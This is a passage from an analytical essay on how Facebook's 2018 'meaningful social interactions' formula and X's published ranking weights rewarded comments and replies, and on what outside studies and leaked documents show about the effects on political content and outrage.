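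Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, compared the complaints with public data for The Washington Post, in a report republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). After 2018, negative posts by Poland's major parties became more likely to get many shares, whereas the successful posts had previously been more mixed. This supports the parties' claim about the incentive, but the data fit their account of their own behaviour less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections and well before MSI, and the ruling Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018.

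The Facebook team hadn't named the party that reported 80%, and Batorski covered only official pages, while much of the fighting took place on unofficial ones. So his analysis doesn't refute the estimate, but it does weaken the case for treating it as typical of Polish politics.

It wasn't typical of Europe either. *Patterns of negative campaigning* (2022), a study of 8,132 hand-coded party posts from twelve countries during the 2019 European campaign, found fewer negative posts than positive or neutral ones, although the negative ones attracted more shares. It concludes that users and algorithms promoted negative campaigning more than the parties did. The study covers only one campaign, held after the change, so it can't establish whether negative posts had also attracted more shares in 2014.

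In Spain, the feed's effect is hard to separate from the effect of political events. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish social and political debate rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, according to the risk firm Constella Intelligence. That period began before Facebook launched MSI, and the constitutional crisis could have caused the rise by itself.

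### Engagement with news

People outside the company could count public likes, comments and shares, but not how many users had seen each post. NewsWhip, a firm that tracks these counts, found that the most-liked Facebook posts of January 2018 came from a wider range of sources than the most-commented ones and tended to be less political (both are listed in its *Likes vs comments on Facebook*). Facebook had only begun to phase in the change that month, so political posts were probably already drawing the most comments before it.

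Nieman Lab's *Two months post News Feed tweak real news is not drowning* (2018) reported that comments were growing two months after the announcement and that, among posts with links, controversial or political ones were more likely to attract them. The most successful posts by brands were still mostly videos, the format whose spread had originally worried Facebook.

From 1 January to 10 March 2019, weekly engagement was nearly 50% higher than in 2018, although the number of posts was roughly constant (Media in Canada's *Engagement on Facebook grows*). Articles on divisive topics had done well, and Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019) attributed this to the new ranking. The Daily Dot reported that pages on both sides of American politics, including that of the television programme The Rachel Maddow Show, stood out for angry reactions.

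It also reported that NewsWhip didn't want to "speculate" about why engagement had gone up. That was wise, because engagement per post can rise when each post reaches more people or when the same number of people respond more, and NewsWhip's totals can't distinguish the two. The increase also followed two years of decline. One would expect such an increase if MSI worked as intended, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the comment weight, and the angry reactions might have had more to do with the news of early 2019.

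*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), which used a larger data set on shared links, found that comments were strongly U-shaped across the ideological range, with more at the two ends than in the middle. If individual users are likely to behave the same way, a higher weight on comments will lift news from both extremes. According to the study, the 2018 update apparently removed a boost for reshares but kept a high weight on comments. That is consistent with the five points for a reshare without text, but less so with the thirty for a reshare with text or with the memos in which Facebook's staff blamed reshares.

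Rewarding comments does not necessarily favour bad news in general. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* found that bad news drew fewer comments than other news, but its posts date from 2020 to 2024, too late to test the effect of the 2018 launch.

### Local parties in the United States

The most systematic outside study of the change, *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022), compared the comments, shares and reactions on posts from the Facebook pages of more than a thousand local Republican and Democratic parties, most of them organised by county. It used a changepoint model, a statistical method that estimates when a series of numbers begins to behave differently, without a date specified in advance.

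For years the two sides had received similar levels of interaction. The model put the break in autumn 2018, when Republican pages began to get far more. The shares before and after are striking:

| Shares of posts by local parties | Republican | Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2018 | 150,862 | 222,297 |
| January to June 2019 | 1,684,586 | 800,659 |

Shares of Republican posts grew about elevenfold and shares of Democratic posts between three- and fourfold, even though the Democrats posted more often in 2019. The change appeared across too many counties for a few viral pages to explain it. There was no comparable increase on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. If Republican supporters had become more enthusiastic about politics everywhere, some of that enthusiasm should have been visible there.

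However, Facebook announced MSI in January 2018, and Democratic pages were still ahead over the following six months. The January weights can't be the whole explanation unless their effect took most of a year to appear, perhaps because parties and their followers needed time to adapt. A later adjustment to the formula is another possible explanation. Reuning told Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, that the break matched information in the 2021 leaks, but that his team could not directly identify the algorithm's effects without access to it.

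Congressional elections also took place in November 2018. The Twitter comparison only partly answers this objection, because the two sites had different users, and a local party's older supporters might well have used only Facebook. The researchers conclude only that it "seems possible" that the change doubled Republican shares relative to Democratic ones.

Even if Facebook's ranking caused the break, the study doesn't show that comments were the reason. Comments, shares and reactions all went up, and more exposure for any reason would raise all three. Local party pages might have gained because their followers knew each other and so escaped the discount for strangers. The researchers measured interaction, not the tone of posts, so the result isn't evidence that Republican pages became angrier or that angrier pages did better.

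In June 2018, Republican Party leaders and Brad Parscale, who had directed Donald Trump's digital strategy in 2016, complained to Facebook executives about the algorithm changes. Within months, however, local Republican pages were getting far more interaction than Democratic ones. Parscale had not changed his mind by 2021, when he told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative video.

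### Facebook's replies

MSI changed the weights Facebook gave to likes, comments and shares, and Zuckerberg called it a "major change" when he announced it. A company spokeswoman later told Metz that it was no "sea change", since Facebook had already used those signals to rank posts. Facebook had indeed used them before, as Mosseri said in 2018.

She also said that Facebook based the metric on a "significant amount of internal and external research" and tested three versions of different strengths on some users before launch. The survey of 69,000 people supports her claim about the amount of research, but its subject was narrower than the decision it supported. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the non-profit Data & Society, observed that the internal note mentions no questions about the content people posted or the comments they might leave. Facebook had asked which kinds of feedback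 people valued, then applied the answers to public arguments among people who might have preferred no feedback at all.

Facebook responded to the charge that the change had made people more divided by saying that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before social media existed. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesman Andy Stone wrote to the Journal. A spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarization, polarization would be rising wherever Facebook is popular, and that it isn't. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes a company statement that engaging with friends and family is better for people's well-being than the alternative.

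These are reasonable answers to the claim that Facebook is the *main* cause of political division. Peretti, the European parties and Facebook's own data scientists had mostly made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and so encouraged people to produce more of them. That could be true even if no reader's opinions changed. The documents contain little about attitudes beyond individual impressions, such as an employee's remark that their mother had "become polarized".

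Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook deliberately pushed angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads next to it. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, offered a better defence, telling Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. Neither man addressed how little intent the system needed to promote angry content. An "angry" reaction earned the same five points as a "love" reaction until Facebook began reducing its weight, and a comment of five different words earned thirty, whatever its tone.

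## Facebook from 2019 to 2025: taking weight off anger, comments and shares

Facebook spent much of the next few years removing parts of the 2018 formula, and each removal was a chance to learn what effect that part had. If people see less false content after Facebook stops counting predicted comments, that suggests the weight on comments had been helping false content spread. But this conclusion is safe only if a comparable group of users kept the old formula and nothing else changed at the same time. Facebook's corrections rarely met both conditions.

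### The angry reaction

From 2017, Facebook counted each of its five new emoji reactions as five likes. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report on the internal documents, the company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so signals a stronger response. In public, it said it weighted reactions only "a little more than likes". In a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced, one employee asked whether the heavier weighting would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. Mark Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use "angry" for things they disliked, although the formula would then show them more posts of that kind.

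In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to that of four likes. In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, toxic political posts and health misinformation. Staff proposed giving different reactions different weights, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. In 2020, after research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, it cut every reaction to 1.5 likes. It then cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Merrill and Oremus date this last change to September 2020, though Metz places it among changes planned for around 1 October.

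Facebook considered public defensibility as well as research when it set the weight to zero. According to a proposal dated 31 July 2020, staff discussed weights of 0 and 0.5 with the communications department to see which was "more externally defendable".

After Facebook cut the weight of the anger reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus don't say how large these effects were or whether Facebook measured them against a control group.

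Critics objected that the Post had made too much of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained that the story dwelt on one emoji when all five had the same weight, and Reason pointed out that people used "love" about 25 times as often. In 2020, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At those rates, the successive weights work out like this:

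| Formula | Likes per "angry" | Likes per "love" | Weekly points from "angry" | Weekly points from "love" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 2.1 billion | 55 billion |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 1.7 billion | 44 billion |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 billion | 16.5 billion |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 22 billion |

Angry reactions clustered on particular posts, although the critics are right about the totals. Under the 2017 weights, a post with 1,000 likes and 1,000 angry reactions would have got five-sixths of its points from the angry reactions, no matter how many "love" reactions other posts received.

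The bigger difficulty is that the final step cut the angry reaction's weight from 1.5 to zero, not from the original 5, so the data scientists in 2020 didn't measure the full effect of the original weight, which could have been larger. The same round of changes also ended the points for deleted comments and single-character ones. By then a comment containing only a full stop had been worth ten times as much as an angry reaction, and people used such comments to manipulate the ranking. Some of the improvement may have come from ending those points, unless Facebook also tested the angry weight by itself.

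The finding on activity is easier to believe. By 2020, angry reactions supplied less than 1% of the points from likes, "love" and "angry" combined, so dropping those points was unlikely to drive anyone away.

Facebook could also cut a post's score after calculating it if the post seemed harmful. In April 2019, it began demoting posts with disproportionate numbers of angry reactions, though the documents don't make clear how widely. That same year, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred points, but some reached a billion. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* puts the penalties at 50% to 90%, so a post with a billion points would keep at least 100 million. Penalties therefore couldn't offset the effect of the weights on the most viral posts, and Facebook had to change the weights.

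### Reshares about politics and health

In spring 2020, Facebook reduced "downstream MSI" for civic (broadly, political) and health posts. This was the boost for posts likely to collect comments and shares further along a chain of reshares. The integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, wanted to extend the change to all other posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented the idea to Zuckerberg and reported in April that he was open to testing it. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, she also wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

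This condition was hard to meet because the downstream term was meant to raise MSI. Removing it would probably have lowered MSI even if users were happier and came back just as often. Judging the proposal by retention would have been fairer.

Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted those posts. The Information, citing The New York Times, reports that early tests made objectionable content less visible but also reduced the number of sessions, a measure of how often people came back. Zuckerberg's worry about a trade-off therefore had some basis, although it didn't apply to the angry reaction.

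In 2019, Facebook began asking some users whether a post was worth their time, and Meta's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) describes moving posts up or down based on the answers. In another test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to this question to its existing signals for ranking political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days, Cunningham and colleagues report.

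### Political posts lose their comment and share predictions

Facebook drew heavy criticism for its part in American politics after the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 10 February it announced tests to reduce political content for a small percentage of people, first in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia and soon afterwards in the United States. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) lists these tests by date.

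On 31 August 2021, Facebook changed how it used engagement signals to rank political posts. It would put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment or share, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback. Axios' *Scoop* also lists survey responses among the signals that would gain weight. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the feed's ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

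In January 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that Facebook had gone further than "less emphasis" and entirely removed predictions of comments and shares from its ranking of civic posts. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes this line from one document about those predictions: "We take away all weight by which we uprank a post". Some of Facebook's researchers had long wanted a change like this, because it didn't require the company to censor viewpoints or rely on imprecise software to find harmful posts. Facebook still needed software to decide which posts were political, and by April 2023 it was using the comments under a post to help make that decision.

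Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, said in May 2022 that people in the tests reported seeing less content they did not find valuable. In July it said that the change was "an effective way to reduce the amount of political content" and that it now applied worldwide.

The July result fits the earlier finding that political tweets drew extra comments, and is decent evidence that the old weights had been increasing the amount of political content in the feed. The May result is weaker evidence that users were better off. People who see fewer political posts will see fewer worthless ones, but also fewer that they would have valued, and Meta didn't say how many of those they missed.

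Political content fell from 6% of what people saw on Facebook in 2020 to 3% by early 2023, according to company figures reported in the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since 2020 was a US presidential election year.

### Demoting whole subjects

In late 2021, Zuckerberg and Meta's board chose a more drastic measure and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. The opening of the Journal's story, reproduced by Election Law Blog, reports that views of publishers that Facebook considered high quality, such as CNN and Fox News, fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. It also reports that complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022, and users disliked the change.

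The Washington Examiner puts the drop for outlets like CNN and Fox News at 40% to 60%. It also says engagement with less trustworthy outlets rose, a stronger claim than the Journal's. Meta had been testing the measure in the United States and Canada, and Zuckerberg ended it by late June 2022. An internal analysis had concluded that heavy demotion would have a "high and inefficient cost", as The Washington Times (2023) also reported.

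Facebook had demoted sensitive subjects, so this was not a failed attempt to stop rewarding comments. Removing the comment and share predictions takes away the extra points a political post gets for provoking a response, so a dull report on a budget loses little compared with an insult. Demoting a subject lowers both, and it affects established news organisations heavily because they cover sensitive subjects every day.

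According to an internal presentation of Facebook's research, most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were seeing, and objected mainly to the divisiveness and misinformation in it. Meta's public explanation had been that people wanted less politics. Both might be true of different users, or of the same user asked in different ways, but only the presentation gives a reason to prefer changing the ranking weights to demoting civic content as a whole.

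The two measures overlapped in time, which makes their effects harder to separate. Techdirt, summarising the Journal, says that the effort to make political posts less viral reduced use of Facebook and that the company accepted the decline, but gives no figure. The share of Americans who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at around 60% throughout, but that measures the company's reputation and doesn't show whether anyone became more or less hostile to the other party.

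### Predicting dislike

Facebook's 2018 formula counted an angry comment in a post's favour, but the company later tested counting viewers' objections against a post. According to a leaked document from 2022, it trained a model on "lightweight negative feedback", such as clicks on the X in a post's corner, to predict whether a viewer would dislike a post, and used the prediction in ranking.

Compared with a control group, users gave better answers to several survey questions, Cunningham and colleagues report:

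| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Post is "worth your time" | +3.3% |
| Post "helps to understand political issues" | +3.9% |
| Post "leads to useful political discussions" | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" | −8% to −10% |

The test produced one of the cleaner results in the leaked material because it had a control group and changed one identifiable thing. It also measured what the feed contained and what people thought of it, and both improved. Cunningham and colleagues don't report what happened to retention.

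Negative feedback is hard to use because people rarely give it. Facebook found that users gave negative feedback about once for every 200 times they gave positive feedback. For both to contribute equally to the average score, the negative signal would need a weight about 200 times as large, which would also magnify any error in the prediction. Meta describes the same shortage with its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, which someone might press once a month while liking or commenting every day. Some people also hide or report posts to reduce the posts' reach among other users.

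### How much of this is about comments

None of Facebook's publicly known corrections took the weight off ordinary comments without changing something else. The change to the downstream term and the 2021 change each affected both comments and shares, and the 2021 change also gave more weight to negative feedback. The 2020 round dropped only single-character and deleted comments, and it also gave reactions new values. Facebook's staff had blamed reshares more than comments from the start, and the results fit their view at least as well as the idea that rewarding comments did the damage.

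The quality of the testing also varies. The predicted-dislike model had a control group. The political-content tests began with a small percentage of users, as a randomized experiment would, but Meta published neither the design nor the numbers. For the harder demotion and the full removal of the comment and share weights, outsiders depend on journalists' selections from leaked documents.

The 2018 formula as a whole did slightly better with users than its reputation suggests. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook compared people who had the new ranking with a group kept off it, the number reporting the highest satisfaction was 0.5% larger under the new ranking. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. The benefit of seeing more of one's friends may have hidden harm from rewarding comments. I still expect removing comment predictions to help with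 political posts, since the mechanism is clear and the indirect evidence mostly supports it, but there is hardly any evidence that it would help with posts like a friend's holiday photos.

### The return of political content in 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending its special treatment of political content. Outsiders can follow the whole episode through public reaction counts. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected these counts for 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations.

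Reactions to news posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024. The outlets didn't post less, and website traffic was fairly stable for those the researchers could check. Over the same period, reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League, rose by 78%, so a general decline in Facebook use is unlikely to explain the drop for news.

Two of the drops were large enough to be statistically clear, but neither can be attributed to the comment weight. Average reactions per post fell from 1,793 to 1,185 around April 2022 and from 845 to 520 around June 2023. The model places the first drop between 14 March and 22 May 2022, shortly before Meta announced wider tests on 24 May and probably while the harder demotion was running in the United States. Reactions did not recover after Meta ended the demotion in June. The second drop followed Meta's decision in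 April 2023 to stop showing people several political posts in a row.

Low-quality outlets lost the most reactions, whereas the Journal had reported that high-quality publishers lost more views. The two findings cover different periods and measure different things. Low-quality outlets also had more reactions to lose, averaging 2,924 per post across the whole data set, compared with 915 for high-quality ones. Reactions are also an awkward substitute for views when comparing outlets by quality, because a change that hid the most provocative posts would reduce reactions more than views.

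After the policy ended, average reactions rose from 633 to 1,193 per post, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. The data stop on 13 February 2025, five weeks after the announcement and just after Donald Trump's second inauguration. Talaga and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the new policy from that of the news.

Meta also seems to have reversed its default for political content. When it introduced the setting in September 2024, users could switch away from the default to see more politics, but by May 2025 switching away from it meant they saw less.

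Stepanov and Gupta don't say in their log's January 2025 entry which signals now count for political posts. In its general explanation of the feed, Meta lists likes, comments and reshares as "explicit signals" and viewing a post as an "implicit" one. If political posts now follow the general rules, predicted comments presumably count for them again.

### What Meta says about its feed now

In June 2023, Meta began publishing the main predictions behind the feed in its Transparency Center, a change it announced in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023). According to that list, the feed uses more than 100 prediction models, which Meta sorts into three groups by how well they indicate that a post is valuable. The top group includes predictions of how likely a viewer is to share a post and how many further comments or replies it will get if the viewer comments on it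 or shares it. The second prediction is very close to the downstream term Facebook reduced for political and health posts in 2020.

The second group includes the chances that the viewer will comment on the post, like it, or find it worth their time. A predicted angry reaction, which once counted as much as five likes, now lowers a post's ranking.

Two newer descriptions from Meta, both updated on 24 June 2026, give comments a smaller role. For posts from friends, groups and followed pages, *Facebook Feed AI system* lists the chance that someone will scroll past, click "Show more" or open a post in full screen, but no separate prediction for comments or shares. The number of comments on a post is still an input to other predictions. For posts from strangers, *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists viewing time, likes, shares, private shares, screenshots and clicks on the X, but not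 comments. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* shows that the "meaningful replies" of 2018 still help determine the order of comments under a post.

Meta describes these lists as only "some of the significant predictions", so a prediction missing from them may still carry weight. Meta doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether a predicted comment now counts as much as fifteen likes, one like or none.

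## X from 2023 to 2026: a heavy weight on replies

Twitter published its ranking weights in 2023, including the weight it gave to a reply, its name for a comment. On 31 March that year the company, which Elon Musk had recently bought and would soon rename X, released part of the code behind "For You", the ranked feed people see when they open the app. Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before.

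### Twenty-seven likes

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* copied the weights from Twitter's public code repository after an early update. The main ones were:

| Predicted action | Weight | Worth in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2 |
| "Good" click on the tweet | 11 | 22 |
| "Good" click on a profile | 12 | 24 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
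| Reply that the tweet's author engages with | 75 | 150 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | −148 |
| Report | −369 | −738 |

A reply was therefore worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. *Engagement Weight Calculator* gives the same weights for likes and replies. But *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023), written within days of the release, put a reply at 27 *retweets*, and this figure still circulates.

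Messing may have mixed up the units, but his other figures (half a retweet for a like, 75 retweets for a reply that the author responds to) match the table exactly, and Narayanan noted that Twitter had already changed the file once since releasing it. The first version may have given a reply 27 points, in which case Messing was right when he wrote and a reply was briefly worth 54 likes. In the version that stayed online, a reply is worth 27 likes.

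The ratio is close to Facebook's in 2018, when a comment was worth 15 or 30 likes. Jeff Allen, the former Facebook data scientist who found the file, compared it to Facebook's meaningful social interactions. Twitter went further by adding 75 points for a reply that the tweet's author engages with, on top of the 13.5 for the reply itself. A tweet certain to get such a reply would earn 88.5 points, as much as 177 certain likes. The formula gave the same weight whether the author thanked the person who replied or insulted them.

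### Which values the feed amplified in 2024

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied whether a feed ranked this way shows people posts that match what they care about. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active X users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains only posts from accounts they follow.

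Participants also answered a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model trained on human judgements rated how strongly each post expressed each value. The researchers looked only at posts from followed accounts and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in For You, calling those values "amplified".

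Posts gained most if they expressed what Schwartz calls conservation, a group of values that includes tradition, obeying rules and the safety of society. Posts about openness to change gained a little. Posts about self-enhancement lost ground, as did posts about self-transcendence, which includes caring for others and protecting nature.

The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with the order in which X amplified them. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are the same, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that they are unrelated. They made the same comparison for the posts participants followed, liked, reposted (X's newer word for retweeted) and replied to:

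| A person's own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts by followed accounts | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, in the replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values participants thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values that went with likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values that went with reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
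| Values that went with replies | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People in both parties mostly followed accounts whose posts expressed their own values. Among those posts, X tended to pick the ones expressing values its users cared about less. Across all participants, the correlation between how much a user cared about a value and how much X amplified it was −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132).

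When the researchers repeated the study under a preregistered plan, they found the same result for Democrats, but for Republicans a slightly negative correlation became slightly positive. In an article for a general audience in Fast Company Middle East, the researchers wrote that X promotes content that contradicts the values of both parties' supporters. The evidence for this is good for Democrats but weak for Republicans.

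The correlations don't measure how different the two feeds were. They compare only rank order, so a feed that made posts about tradition 1% more likely to appear could produce the same number as one that made them twice as likely. They also describe how For You differs from the posts available to it. Someone who follows like-minded accounts may still get a ranked feed that mostly fits their values, though less closely than the Following feed. The measure also leaves out the posts from strangers that For You includes.

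### How replies might drive the mismatch

Since people follow accounts that suit their values, Epstein and colleagues looked for the source of the mismatch in the engagement signals X's system learns from. For 24 hours after collecting the feeds, the extension recorded which posts participants liked, reposted and replied to. Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that fitted people's values, but replies did not, and Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. The researchers connect this to earlier work on a "confrontation effect", in which people engage with political posts because they disagree with them.

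Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but under the 2023 weights they could have supplied between half and two-thirds of the points from likes, reposts and replies. In 100 such actions, 6.8 replies at 13.5 points each come to about 92 points. The other 93.2 actions come to 47 points if they are all likes and 93 if they are all reposts. X's formula adds up predictions rather than past actions, but an accurate model's predictions should average out to about how often people take each action.

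The researchers infer a loop from this. A Democrat sees a post that offends their values and replies to object. X's model then predicts that this person is likely to reply to similar posts, and the heavy weight on replies moves those posts up the feed, where they draw more objections. The researchers call this a flywheel. Epstein also described it as a "feedback loop of outrage baiting" in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

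The study observed the replies and the mismatched feed in this loop, but not the learning between them. The researchers took the importance of replies from weights that X had published almost a year and a half before they collected their data.

### Other explanations for the mismatch

The recorded replies came after the recorded feeds, so they can't have caused the ranking that the study measured. Participants probably behaved much the same the week before, so earlier replies could have influenced the ranking, but the feeds could also have influenced the replies. People can reply only to posts they see, and a feed with many clashing posts gives them more to object to. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same people liked and reposted things that suited them from the same feeds.

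The evidence about replies is also thin. The extension captured 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. The estimates of which values attract replies are based on those few dozen cases, so they are less precise than they look when the correlations are averaged over hundreds of participants. Figures as close to zero as −0.070 and 0.056 could easily change sign with another day's data.

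A simpler possible explanation for the gap between the parties is that X promoted the same values to everyone. This is consistent with the paper, which describes one amplification estimate for each value that the researchers compare with each participant's own ranking. A feed that promoted posts about tradition and security to all users would fit Republicans better if they cared more about those values.

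Total engagement fits this explanation, since the posts that got the most likes, reposts and replies from all users on X expressed values closer to those of the Republican participants. A system that favoured popular posts would produce a similar gap even if Democrats never argued with opponents.

Other actions may have had the same effect as replies. In 2023, "good" clicks had weights almost as large as a reply's, but the researchers analysed only likes, reposts and replies. Someone who opened an infuriating thread to read the arguments without replying may still have caused the system to show them more threads like it. Messing also found that the 2023 code could double the score of a paying subscriber's posts for people who didn't follow the subscriber and quadruple it for those who did. If X still did this in 2024, and subscribers wrote more about public order than other accounts did,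 their posts would have ranked higher for a reason unrelated to replies.

Epstein and colleagues present the flywheel as a possibility and say it needs a causal test. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content overall, or that Democrats might engage more with posts they disagree with, but said he didn't want to speculate too much.

Some coverage of the study was less careful. 404 Media's headline calls the amplified posts ragebait, but the study measured values, and a post praising tradition need not make anyone angry. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper's figures suggest the opposite for likes and reposts, which were 93% of the recorded actions.

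Experiments that assign people to a chronological feed can show what X's ranking does as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the weight on replies. To measure that effect, X would have to lower the weight for a random group of users and change nothing else. In July 2026 the company changed how it counted replies, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

### A bonus for mutual follows

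That July, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals, the accounts they follow that also follow them. According to Social Media Today, he said this data had been missing from the algorithm, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". He also expected the tweak to help people find others with common interests, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

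X's system probably already collected data on mutual follows, though the ranking formula may not have used it. What appears to be an earlier version of X's documentation lists mutual-follow graphs and scores among the information the system gathers for each request.

Bier described the change differently on 18 August, the day after Epstein and colleagues published their study. He had left the job by then. 404 Media quotes him as saying it was "no longer true" that X favoured replies in this way. "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor," he wrote, meaning the model's estimate of how likely someone is to reply. He said X had known that angry replies led people to see more of the same, so it had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which had cut ragebait about tenfold.

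The account of the cause by X's former head of product is the best available support for the loop that Epstein and colleagues proposed. He had seen the company's internal data, and X had little to gain from his saying that its reply predictions had been spreading ragebait. But he did have a reason to exaggerate how well the company had fixed the problem.

The "15x" doesn't match the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the repository, found that X *adds* 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the author is a mutual, making it 20, or four times the usual weight. The bonus applies only to original posts, not to replies or reposts. It also affects only the reply term, so a mutual's post gains very little if the viewer is unlikely to reply.

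Bier gave no data for the tenfold drop, didn't define ragebait, and didn't explain how X had measured the change. A large drop is possible for some people. Only about 35 posts reach the feed per request, so promoting friends' posts pushes others out. Someone with many active mutuals might lose most of the ragebait in their feed.

But the bonus doesn't lower the score of a stranger's provocative post. People with few mutual follows would see nearly the same feed as before, and mutuals who post ragebait would get the bonus too. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes its reporter's own feed that August as "an endless cavalcade of right-leaning troll accounts". One reporter's feed can't refute an average, but X hasn't offered an average for comparison.

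### The weights of August 2026

In the same month, X released much more of its code, including the weights. *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (Kumari, 2026) reports that outside researchers reviewed the code before its release. X held back the systems that use Grok, its AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link to share it and −234 for a report. Social Media Today gives the same weight for a report, along with −59 for muting the author, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block.

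X was still favouring replies when Bier said that it wasn't. A predicted reply counted as much as ten predicted likes, down from 27 in 2023. On a mutual's original post, it counted as much as 40. The published weights don't show when the ordinary reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5. If X had already lowered it by autumn 2024, replies influenced the feeds that Epstein and colleagues collected less than the 2023 figures suggest. In the earlier example, if all the other actions were likes, replies would supply about 42% of the points at a weight of 5, compared with 66% at 13.5.

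The weights of the two years aren't strictly comparable, because X had built a new prediction model in the meantime and its estimates may run higher or lower than the old ones. Still, the invented photo and provocation from the start show what the bonus can do. The photo had a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, and the provocation had 3% and 2%:

| Weights and authors | Photo | Provocation | On top |
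|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.118 | 0.285 | Provocation |
| August 2026, viewer follows both, neither a mutual | 0.075 | 0.115 | Provocation |
| August 2026, photo from a mutual | 0.150 | 0.115 | Photo |
| August 2026, photo from a mutual, provocation from a stranger | 0.150 | 0.086 | Photo |

The last row also reflects X's practice of multiplying the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. That discount alone would not have put the photo ahead, because without the bonus the photo scores 0.075 and the provocation 0.086. Facebook tried a similar remedy in 2018, multiplying interactions between strangers by 0.3. X's version is stronger for replies, which count 20 on a mutual's original post and 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 on a stranger's.

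### Why a report doesn't cancel 468 likes

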